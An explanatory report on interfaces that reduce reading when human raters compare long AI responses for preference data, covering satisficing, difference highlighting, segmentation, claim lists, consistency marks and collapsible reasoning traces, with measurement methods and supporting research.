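# Interface designs that reduce reading when people compare long AI responses

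## Comparing two long responses

In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two AI responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. AI companies and researchers collect thousands of these choices to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to rank finished models against each other. The people who choose, called raters, range from crowdworkers to practising lawyers and programmers. Some chatbots also ask their ordinary users to choose.

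Someone comparing two legal memos or two research reports has pages to read before making one choice, and raters often read only part of each text. Designers have tried several kinds of interface to reduce the reading, for example by highlighting where the two texts differ or by turning each into a list of short claims. These aids may help raters catch more errors, or they may just change which parts raters skip. The usual ways of scoring raters do not always distinguish between these two outcomes.

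### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord who has stopped answering, and the chatbot's developer wants to know which of two draft responses is better. Each is thirty sentences long and opens with sound advice about writing a formal letter. Near the end, response A gives the wrong deadline for filing a claim.

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes what a rater has to do to compare two long responses, A and B. The rater starts with the prompt and any earlier conversation, because the responses are being judged as answers to a particular question. The rater then reads both responses in full and looks for parts that correspond, sometimes going back and forth between them. For example, A's passage on deadlines may correspond to one four paragraphs higher up in B. The rater forms a small preference on each difference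 and weighs these together to make the final choice. If each response has thirty sentences, there are 900 possible pairings of a sentence in A with a sentence in B. Nobody goes through them all, but the rater does have to remember a good deal of A while reading B, and with long texts people forget things or never compare them.

Raters usually record their choice on a graded scale. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings on more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five raters rated each pair on a six-point scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The responses averaged about 1,700 characters, probably a little under 300 words, which is short compared with a research report.

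The time people take to compare two long responses varies widely. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) recorded an average of 419 seconds (about seven minutes) for a plain choice between two long responses. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written legal work, and the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. Under the guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), raters are supposed to spend 10 to 15 minutes on average comparing a pair of AI-written research reports, and the researchers flag and resample any pair that a rater finishes in under three. More than half of the lawyers' comparisons would have been flagged under that rule. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that the lawyers were careless, but two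 minutes is a short time to compare two pieces of legal work.

### How the choices train a model

The best-known use of these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect the choices from pairwise comparisons, called preference data, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

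*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Here R is the score of a response to the prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

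The formula does not include the rater's reasons. If raters prefer response A in the deposit example because it looks more thorough, the reward model learns to score responses like A higher, even though A gives the wrong deadline. Lambert also notes that the chosen response only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. AI models now supply some of the preference judgements that people used to make, though Lambert says the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

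A single human choice may not be a reliable signal of preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF assumes raters have a preference and that the task captures it. They accept that this is plausible where one response is clearly better, and worry most about value-laden or ambiguous questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and picked the same side 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where the first verdict had been "much better" and 58.6% where it had been "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample was small and participants were judging answers to their own chatbot queries, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks.

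### Satisficing and its shortcuts

Satisficing means giving an answer that seems good enough without doing all the work the task requires. Herbert Simon coined the word for decisions in general, and Jon Krosnick applied it to survey answers that respondents had hardly thought about. As *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) summarises it, a survey respondent can skip or shorten any of four mental steps (comprehension, retrieval, judgement and the selection of a response), and does so more often when questions are long or complex, or come late in the survey. A session of long pairwise comparisons can easily meet all these conditions.

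Stopping early is sometimes right. If response B opens by misreading the tenant's question, its other twenty-nine sentences are unlikely to make up for that. Stopping early is harmful when the two openings look equally good and the important difference comes later.

Researchers have observed people reading mainly the opening of a response. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 prompts and response pairs and had 300 raters uncover it with the mouse as they read. Raters rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more towards the end, especially in the response they went on to reject. These responses averaged fewer than 150 words. Some participants complained that the mouse slowed them down, which may have encouraged skipping, but Lambert lists the same tendency, called prefix bias, among the known biases of preference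 data.

Raters can also judge by length or formatting, which they can see at a glance. Yang and colleagues had an AI model write legal work at three levels of quality, and the better versions tended to be longer. To test the effect of length, they regenerated the weaker output in some pairs to reverse which was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. The estimate assumes that extra length helps a good output as much as brevity hurts it. It also doesn't measure bias alone, since covering edge cases takes more words.

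Shuffling which response appears on the left exposes raters who always click the same side, and Ghafouri and colleagues list this kind of order test as a way to detect satisficing. The test doesn't catch raters who always pick the longer response, because they pick it wherever it appears.

When the interface provides a summary of the text, raters can take another shortcut by reading the summary and trusting it to represent the rest.

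### Four kinds of interface

Difference highlighting marks where two responses differ or agree. Segmentation splits a long response into units that the rater sees or judges separately. Claim lists, such as the one in Shi and colleagues' DxHF interface, break a response into atomic claims, short sentences that each state one piece of information, so that the rater can check them one by one. Collapsible traces hide a model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before or alongside an answer, under headings or summaries that the rater can click to open.

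All of these designs direct the rater's attention to some passages and away from others, so the rater can miss an unmarked error, which is one in a passage that the interface did not highlight, list or show by default. For example, if response A gives the wrong deadline for filing a claim and its summary reads "explains the deadline for filing a claim", a rater who reads only the summary cannot see the error.

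Over-reliance means accepting what an AI or an interface suggests when it is wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes it as a standard of acceptance too lenient for the stakes. It cites a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more willing to take its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. An aid can therefore look helpful in the cases where it is right, and anyone testing it has to measure both how many errors people catch and how often they leave correct material alone.

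### Measuring what raters catch

Time per comparison is the easiest measure to collect. Inter-rater agreement, how often raters give the same judgement, comes next. Two raters who choose between A and B by tossing coins will agree on half the pairs, so researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If two raters agree on 75% of pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.5. CH-Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47, which they call moderate, for choices between long responses. They used a version for more than two raters. Weighted versions, used for graded scales, penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

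Accuracy is the share of a rater's judgements that match a reference label, the answer that an experiment counts as correct. The label may be the checked solution to a mathematics problem or another person's preference. Shi and colleagues score their raters against choices recorded in an older preference dataset, so accuracy in their study is a form of agreement between people.

The most direct measures of how well raters catch errors require material whose errors the experimenter already knows. The error detection rate is the share of wrong answers, or wrong steps, that a rater marks as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct ones that the rater marks as wrong. Both come from signal detection theory, a framework for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty that *Beyond detection rate* introduces in the context of sustained attention. These terms can have different meanings in the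 literature on AI advice. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" is the acceptance of correct advice and a "false alarm" is the acceptance of incorrect advice, so a high false alarm rate indicates too much trust rather than too much suspicion, as it would in error detection.

The invented figures below show why one rate is not enough. A rater judges 200 answers from their full text, then a comparable 200 from summaries. Half the answers in each group are wrong.

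| | Full text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers marked wrong | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 40 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 40 | 20 |
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 80 |
| Error detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

With summaries, the rater accepts 120 answers instead of 80 but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The change would look like a clear gain to someone who checked only the right answers, because the rater wrongly rejects half as many of them.

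Signal detection theory puts this into two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person separates the two kinds of answer, and response bias, written c, is the person's general leaning towards one verdict. Studies of perception such as *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* compute them from the two rates, and for error detection the formulas become:

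d′ = z(error detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(error detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. For the full text, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09, and for the summaries it is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09. The bias is −0.29 for the full text and +0.29 for the summaries, where a positive value means readers tend to answer "no error here".

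Accuracy stayed level in the table only because half of the answers were wrong. If the same rater judged 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones at the same two rates, adding the summaries would raise accuracy from 64% to 76% but reduce the number of errors caught from 32 to 24. Any interface that makes people more trusting will score higher on a test set made mostly of correct answers.

Researchers can also mistake greater suspicion for better judgment. Bad News is an online game meant to teach players to spot fake headlines. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered study with Indian participants, found no significant improvement in players' ability to tell true headlines from fake ones. An earlier meta-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that players became more likely to call any headline false. Counting only the fake headlines that players rejected would therefore have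 made the game look successful.

Choosing response B over response A does not show whether the rater found an error in either one. A rater can overlook an error, such as a wrong deadline, and still pick B because it reads better. To learn about error detection from a comparison task, researchers have to ask raters about errors separately or use pairs that differ in little besides a known error.

Faster work is weak evidence for the same reason. People save time by skipping filler, but also by skipping the paragraph with the mistake. Yang and colleagues found that lawyers took less than half as long to compare outputs as to score them against a checklist, and that the comparisons recovered the intended quality order better. However, they add that some of the time saved may come from rules of thumb, such as favouring the longer output.

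High agreement can come from shared shortcuts. Two raters who always pick the longer response will agree on every pair without reading a word, and two raters who read the same summary will also tend to agree. In the mouse-tracking data of de Langis and colleagues, raters who agreed with each other had uncovered 58% of the words and raters who disagreed 57%, a difference well within chance, so agreement was no guide to how much they had read. Data cleaning can also raise agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, but only after keeping the three judgements on each pair that agreed most and dropping pairs on which even those were far apart. This is a reasonable way to clean a dataset, but it would also discard the judgement of a rater who, alone among five, read to the end and noticed an error such as a wrong deadline.

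## How the interfaces are built

Suppose a rater sees the prompt "Give me a short history of the Golden Gate Bridge" with these two responses:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Construction of the Golden Gate Bridge began in January 1933. | Joseph Strauss led the engineering team. |
| 2 | Joseph Strauss was the chief engineer. | Workers started on the project in January 1933. |
| 3 | The bridge opened in May 1937. | The bridge opened in May 1935. |
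| 4 | Its main span was the longest in the world. | No suspension bridge had a longer main span. |
| 5 | It held that record until 1964. | A New York bridge took that title in 1964. |

The bridge opened in 1937, so B's third sentence is wrong. The rest is right. At 74 words, the pair is too short to need a reading aid, but its length makes it easy to see how each design handles the wrong date.

### Difference highlighting

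The simplest way to highlight differences is a word-level diff, a relative of the software that programmers use to compare two versions of a file. It looks for the longest common subsequence: the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. To find it, the software fills in a grid. The cell L(i, j) holds the length of the longest common subsequence of A's first i words and B's first j words. The edges of the grid are zero, and two rules fill in the rest:

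If word i of A is the same as word j of B: L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1

If the two words differ: L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1)

The last cell gives the length for the full texts, and tracing the path back from that cell recovers the words. The interface leaves those words plain and marks all the others.

This works very well on the third sentences alone. They share "The bridge opened in May", so the diff marks only 1937 and 1935. On the full responses, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the longest common subsequence has just 13 words out of 37. With marked words in bold, the rater would see something like this:

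| Response A | Response B |
|---|---|
| **Construction of** the **Golden Gate Bridge began** in January 1933. **Joseph Strauss was the chief engineer.** The bridge opened in May **1937**. **Its** main span **was the longest in the world. It held** that **record until** 1964. | **Joseph Strauss led the engineering team. Workers started on** the **project** in January 1933. The bridge opened in May **1935**. **No suspension bridge had a longer** main span. **A New York bridge took** that **title in** 1964. |

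The diff marks about two thirds of the words. The wrong year is one of 24 marked words in B, and most of the others are harmless rewording. Joseph Strauss's name is marked even though it is in both responses, because a common subsequence has to keep the order. The start of construction comes before Strauss's name in A and after it in B, so the software can match one or the other but not both.

A word-level diff works well for two drafts of the same text, where most sentences are unchanged. Two responses from a language model are more often paraphrases of each other, and the looser the paraphrase, the closer the diff comes to marking everything. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of "X is large" and "X is big", which mean the same thing but are treated as partly different by a count of shared words.

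*LLM Comparator*, by Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, describes a Google tool that instead uses green for words that appear in both responses, so 1937 and 1935 would stay plain. The tool is for model developers rather than raters. An AI judge has already compared two models' outputs on hundreds or thousands of prompts, usually several times each, and the developer wants to know where the new model wins and why. Each pair of responses gets a table row of fixed height, so the developer has to scroll inside the cell or expand it to read a long response in full.

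Another column summarises the judge's reasons, but only from the ratings that favour the winning response. If four of six ratings favour response B, the summary covers those four, and a developer would have to open the individual ratings to find a wrong date mentioned in one of the other two. In a survey of 26 users, 22 rated the usability of reading individual responses four or five out of five. The survey measured satisfaction and did not test whether the green highlights helped anyone notice an error.

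To get past rewording, software can compare sentences by meaning. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The interface compares every sentence in A with every sentence in B, 25 pairs in this case, and treats the closest pairs as matches if their similarity is above a threshold. It can then grey out the matched sentences and highlight the rest.

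This fixes the ordering problem, because A's first sentence can match B's second. But the third sentences differ by only one digit, making them the most similar pair. Any threshold low enough to match the paraphrases will almost certainly match these two, and the interface will grey out the wrong date. The fifth sentences have much less in common and might fall below the threshold. The rater would then see two true sentences highlighted and the false one greyed out, as if the responses agreed on it.

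Kahng and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used embeddings to group the AI judge's reasons. "Provides more creative text" and "provides more detailed text" could be put in the same group, because embeddings reflect sentence structure as well as meaning. They reduced the problem by averaging the embeddings of several paraphrases of each reason.

A stronger fix adds a second check. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) grouped 70 million claims from 27 language models by meaning. They used embeddings only to find likely matches, then had another model test whether each claim implied the other. "Opened in May 1937" does not imply "opened in May 1935", so a test like this should keep the two apart. However, the method also left some claims out of groups where they belonged, with an estimated missing rate of 13.79%. A highlighting interface would mark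 each of these paraphrases as a difference.

Some variants need less computation. The interface can match sentences by embedding and then run a word-level diff inside each matched pair, or it can always mark numbers and dates that differ between matched sentences. Designers can also use position as a clue, as in positional diction clustering, which one of the later experiments tested. None of these variants will mark an error that both responses share, so if A had also given 1935, the interface would not have highlighted the date.

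### Segmentation

Segmentation requires a rule for where to divide the text. Software can identify sentences by punctuation, paragraphs by line breaks, and sections by headings. With smaller units, people can locate a problem more precisely, but they have more units to judge. Two thirty-sentence responses contain sixty sentences but perhaps only a dozen paragraphs.

The units can then appear in aligned rows, with each part of A beside the part of B on the same subject. This layout is close to ideal for the bridge responses because it would put "opened in May 1937" directly beside "opened in May 1935", so the rater would not have to remember one date while searching for the other. An empty cell can also show an omission. But aligned rows depend on the same matching as the highlights, and they rearrange at least one response, so the rater no longer reads it in the order its user would.

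Alternatively, the interface can show one unit at a time. This makes it harder to skip the end of a response. But if B's third sentence appears by itself, a rater who doesn't know when the bridge opened sees no conflicting date and has no reason to question the one given.

A unit can also depend on the text before it. Readers can't tell what "It held that record until 1964" refers to without the previous sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) includes the example of a bullet point that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources". Depending on the line that introduces the list, this could be advice or a report of what a company has done, and only the report can be true or false.

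Software that processes text in pieces has the same difficulty. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) cuts long responses into chunks of about 300 characters, preferably at paragraph breaks, and gives its AI model the previous chunk as context. An interface for people could likewise show the previous unit in grey, though this would add some reading.

This kind of context does not help with contradictions between distant units. Suppose B had ended by saying that construction took more than four years. A reader with the whole text could see that this contradicts a start in January 1933 and an opening in May 1935, but a rater who judged the sentences separately might accept each of them.

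### From sentences to atomic claims

A claim list goes further than segmentation because software rewrites the text as well as splitting it. Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify method follows the usual steps. It splits a response into sentences and gives each one to a language model with some of the surrounding text. The model discards sentences that contain nothing checkable and removes the opinions from those that mix opinion with fact.

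Next it looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy it is and which year. If the question and the nearby sentences make this clear, the model rewrites the sentence with the answers filled in. If they don't, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. Finally, the model splits the remaining sentences into claims that make sense alone, and puts any context it inferred in square brackets so readers can tell what it added.

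A list for response B might read:

- Joseph Strauss led the engineering team for the Golden Gate Bridge.
- Workers started on the Golden Gate Bridge in January 1933.
- The Golden Gate Bridge opened in May 1935.
- No suspension bridge had a longer main span than the Golden Gate Bridge in 1935.
- A New York bridge took the record for longest main span in 1964.

The wrong date is now easy to isolate and look up. But B's fourth sentence did not give a year, so the software copied the wrong one from the sentence before.

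The list of claims is also longer than the response, at 57 words against 37, because each claim has to name its subject again. Liu and colleagues compared three methods on 200 long AI responses, and the methods produced between 26 and 53 claims per response on average. A rater who reads every claim may not save any reading. To read less, the rater has to skip claims or use an interface that picks out the ones worth checking.

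Some systems add automatic checks. Tran and colleagues use the example of a sentence that dates Albert Einstein's publication of special relativity to 1905 and his Nobel Prize to 1921. Their software splits the sentence at "and" into a list of two claims, and replaces the "He" that begins the second claim with Einstein's name. It also uses pattern matching to check that every date, number and name in the original appears in the list. This catches a missing date but not a misplaced one, since a list that swapped 1905 and 1921 would still contain both.

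The software removes repetition by deleting one of any two claims whose cosine similarity is 0.92 or more. This is sensible within one response, but an interface that merged claims from A and B this way could treat the two opening dates as duplicates and delete the evidence that the responses disagree.

The language model that writes the claims may replace B's wrong opening date for the bridge with the correct one, 1937. The rater then sees a correct claim and can't tell that the response was wrong. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a system that tells the model to copy claims word for word, so that it does not silently correct them. This conflicts with replacing pronouns and adding missing context, which require some rewriting.

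### What claim extraction loses or invents

Software that splits a response into a list of claims can leave out the response's errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a false sentence, "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." If the list contains only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician," it is entirely true and the error is missing. The length of the list also depends on the method. Across the same set of AI-written biographies, the methods compared in the paper produced between 20 and 42 claims per biography that the original text supported, so changing the method can double the length of a rater's list.

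Metropolitansky and Larson measured three kinds of defect in claims taken from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. They checked whether each claim followed from the source text and how many of a sentence's checkable details appeared in the list of claims. To measure lost context, they wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched the web for evidence on both versions, and recorded how often the verdict changed. In one of their examples, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" was taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. Smith may oppose other regulations, and a fact-checker who found evidence of this would wrongly reject the claim.

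The table gives their results for Claimify and three earlier methods, recalculated as failure rates. The last column uses their Google searches.

| Method | Claims that did not follow from the source | Checkable details missing from the list | Claims whose verdict changed with fuller context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 10.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 3.4% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
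| VeriScore | 0.8% | 43.9% | 11.9% |

VeriScore's claims contained the least invented content but left out the most detail, and DnD's did the reverse. A designer who checked only whether the listed claims were faithful would choose VeriScore, and raters would never see more than two fifths of the checkable details. Noise from the web searches probably explains some of the changed verdicts, but the figures are similar for all four methods, which suggests that lost context is hard to avoid. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, extracted the claims and did most of the scoring. The researchers reviewed a sample of its coverage labels by hand and agreed with 97%.

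Newer systems produce fewer claims that the source doesn't support, especially on easy material. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, fewer than 1% of claims from biographies were unsupported. On longer answers about subjects such as virology and business, the rate ranged from 1.5% to 9.4%, depending on the method and the AI model that judged it. The worst results came from a method that forces every claim into the form subject, relation, object, which leaves little room for conditions and dates. TriQua stores such details separately. It would record "the bridge opened" as the core of a claim and "May 1935" as a qualifier, so that a checker can mark the date alone as wrong.

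Human reviewers also found few invented claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims from 15 responses and found one that misstated the source and 13 that needed more context. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors judged 46 claims from 20 sentences and found few failures. In the typical failures, the software stated cautious findings as firm ones or omitted the size of an effect, which matters to anyone checking medical text.

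Omissions are harder to eliminate, partly because designers have to trade them off against claim quality. Wright and colleagues tried three prompts for splitting text into claims. The prompt that scored best for claim quality missed an average of 0.25 relevant claims per three sentences, and the one that scored worst missed 0.06. They chose the best-scoring prompt because a missing claim did little harm to their study, but it could matter a lot to a rater looking for errors. At that rate, a thirty-sentence response would lose two or three claims, and nothing would show the rater which ones.

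Splitting text into smaller claims does not always help automatic fact-checkers either. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found a trade-off between the accuracy splitting adds and the noise it introduces. Liu and colleagues gave AI checkers short claims along with the evidence, and the checkers did best when they judged each claim without splitting it further. DxHF, the claim-list interface for raters, depends on the same kind of extraction, so its experimental results reflect what the software leaves out as well as the layout.

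### Marking claims by consistency

The interface in *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) suggests which claims to doubt, which a claim list alone does not do. It bases these suggestions on how consistently a model repeats itself. It was designed for checking one response at a time, but the method could be applied to each response in a comparison.

For response B, RELIC would send the same prompt to the same model again, perhaps twenty times. It would extract the claim that the bridge opened in May 1935 and turn it into the question "When did the Golden Gate Bridge open?" A question-answering model then looks for an answer in each new response, and another model groups answers that mean the same, such as "Spanish" and "from Spain". The rater sees a small bar above the keyword in the original text. The bar is blue for the share of responses that support the claim, orange for the share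 that contradict it, and empty for the share that don't address it. Clicking the bar opens a list of the alternative answers, with links to the sentences they came from.

If most of the new responses give 1937, a long orange bar appears over "1935", and the rater learns the likely correction without searching the web. If the model has learned the wrong date and repeats it every time, the bar is blue. *DECK* (2026) calls a claim "entrenched" when it repeats a common misconception in this way. It also notes that matching paraphrased or reordered claims across responses is still an open problem, so some bars will be wrong even when the model is consistent.

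Ten people tried RELIC on an AI-written biography. On average, they rated the interface 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use but only 4.6 for their confidence when using it. The study had no comparison group and didn't count the errors people caught, so it shows that people can use RELIC but not whether it helps them check text better.

RELIC also has a panel that lists every atomic claim, but four of the ten participants said they rarely used it. One had forgotten about it until the researchers gave a hint, and explained that "the highlighted text takes almost all my attention". This is only one person's remark, but it describes how highlighting can draw a reader away from an unmarked error. The bars also did not cover a phrase about what Featherstone was best known for, and one participant had to select it by hand to have it checked.

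### Collapsible reasoning traces

Suppose response B says the bridge opened in May 1935. In its reasoning trace, the model got that date by taking the start of construction, January 1933, and adding the little over two years that a bridge of this size probably takes. A rater could learn from the trace that the date was a guess, but not from the answer. Whether the rater finds out depends on how the designer collapses the trace.

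The designer has to decide how much of the model's reasoning stays visible. A single line saying that the model has finished thinking hides all of it. A heading such as "Recalling key dates" shows the subject. A summary such as "Worked out when the bridge opened from the start of construction" nearly reveals the problem, but it still omits the word "probably", which would alert a careful reader.

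The model that wrote the trace or a second model can write the summaries, or the software can display the first sentence of each step. A model's summary is usually easier to read, but it may omit a doubtful step or make it look sounder than it is. First sentences are faithful to the trace but often uninformative.

Raters can usually vote without opening the trace. An interface could require them to open it first, but that would not show that they had read it. Research prototypes such as ReTrace and ReasonDiag turn the trace into interactive visualisations.

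In several chat products, no click leads to the original text. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed seven companies in March 2026, citing their developer documentation:

| Company | What the chat product shows | What developers can retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | Summary |
| Google | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic | Summary | Raw trace |
| xAI | Summary | Nothing |
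| DeepSeek | Raw trace | Raw trace |
| Qwen | Raw trace | Raw trace |
| Mistral | Raw trace | Raw trace |

Chen and colleagues use "summary" to mean a description that the company controls and that does not reproduce the trace word for word. They say such summaries aim to reduce information overload and limit leaks of sensitive material. Companies can change these displays at any time, so the table may be out of date. Where it still holds, a person who opens the reasoning in one of the first four products sees a summary and can't check it against the original trace.

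### What labelling tools show

Researchers who collect pairwise comparisons often use ready-made annotation software, whose basic templates are simple. Label Studio's *Side-by-Side LLM Output Comparison* template puts the prompt above two boxes of text, and the rater clicks the better one. Potato's *Pairwise Comparison Annotation* offers either two clickable tiles, with an optional "no preference" button, or a slider that runs from one response to the other.

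Neither template includes difference highlighting, segmentation or a claim list. Potato can require raters to choose a response before they continue, and in tile mode they can choose by pressing the 1 or 2 key. Its instructions for pairwise comparison don't mention any check that the rater has reached the end of either response.

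## What theory predicts about reading less

A claim list splits one large judgement into many small ones, and experiments since the 1970s suggest that this can make people more accurate. But a list, like a set of highlights, also directs the rater's attention to particular places. In visual search experiments, people given reliable hints about where to look search the rest of the image less thoroughly. Theory therefore gives reasons to expect that a reading aid could lead raters to catch either more errors or fewer.

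### Several small judgements

According to the decomposition principle, people judge more accurately if they split a problem into parts, judge each part and then combine the results. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested this on 151 students at the Wharton School. Roughly half of the students estimated quantities directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The others answered a series of easier questions, such as what percentage of people smoked cigarettes, how many they smoked a day and how many cigarettes there are in a pound of tobacco. Simple arithmetic turned those answers into an estimate.

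The researchers expected decomposition to help in most cases, and to help most where people knew least. They scored each estimate by the factor by which it missed, so if the true figure was 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both scored 5. These are the median scores for one group of 50 students, with the easiest question first:

| Question | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US families, 1970 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
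| High-school dropouts, 1969 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Polaroid colour films used, 1970 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced, 1969 | 18.0 | 7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest, 1972 | 831.3 | 147.8 |

Across all three groups, the students who worked in parts did significantly better on nine of 13 such comparisons and worse on one.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) later narrowed the claim. They reanalysed two published studies and found that decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six others. Their own experiments, with 280 people, again showed a benefit for such problems.

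Shi and colleagues cite the decomposition principle as the basis of DxHF, their claim-list interface, but a rater's task differs from the students' in three ways. Armstrong and colleagues expected errors in the parts to offset each other, as when someone guesses too many smokers but too few cigarettes per smoker. A rater who overlooks a wrong deadline does not make up for it by being too strict about another claim. Armstrong and colleagues also chose parts that people were likely to know something about, whereas software that extracts claims doesn't select them on that basis. Most importantly, the students had to answer every part. Their results support judging a whole response claim by claim, but they don't show what happens when a rater skips half of the claims.

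### Attention outside the marks

Computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas of a scan for radiologists, resembles highlighting. To study its effects with simpler images, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, asked people to find a letter T among rotated Ls on a grainy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. In the other two groups, every image with a T also had a red circle, which surrounded the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. The analysis covered 163 people.

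| | No circles | Circle right 75% of the time | Circle right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the T when the circle marked it | – | 89% | 84% |
| Found the T when the circle was elsewhere | – | 42% | 62% |
| Found the T overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |

The more accurate circles helped overall, raising sensitivity (d′) from 2.12 to 2.87 with no significant change in false alarms. But people with these circles found only 42% of the unmarked Ts, while people without circles found 63%. People with the more accurate circles also gave up sooner. On images with a circle but no T, they answered after 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 seconds for people without circles on images with no T. The less accurate circles did not have this effect.

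A mark can also change how people judge what they find. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the software had marked the wrong place. Similarly, a rater might read a sentence and trust it because the software had not marked it.

Showing the marks later may help. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had twenty people without medical training search mammograms, one in ten of which contained a cancer. They missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared only after they had given a first answer, and false alarms did not increase. An interface for raters could likewise hold back its highlights until the rater had read both responses, though this would save no reading. Making the marks optional worked less well. In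 another experiment, participants asked to see them on only 34% of trials.

Marking every candidate avoids the problem of selection. *Errors in visual search* describes experiments in which marking every letter reduced misses but slowed the search. Segmentation is more like marking every candidate than like highlighting, as long as the interface shows every unit.

Searching for a letter takes a few seconds and requires no understanding of an argument, so these effects may differ in size for long texts. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment on a task closer to a rater's, in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications, some with AI recommendations. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with a worse one.

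Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a recruiter can either spend effort C investigating to be certain of the right answer, or follow the AI. The recruiter investigates only if, after seeing the AI's advice, they put the chance that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, a recruiter who is 60% sure will investigate and one who is 90% sure won't. A better AI makes recruiters surer, so they investigate less often and miss its remaining mistakes.

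Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, also model a person who works with a machine under cognitive limits, but their different assumptions give a different result. In their model, highly accurate machine input can lead people to make more effort, particularly when they are short of time or doing several things at once. Many raters work under time pressure, so a good aid need not make them less careful.

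### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by being right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

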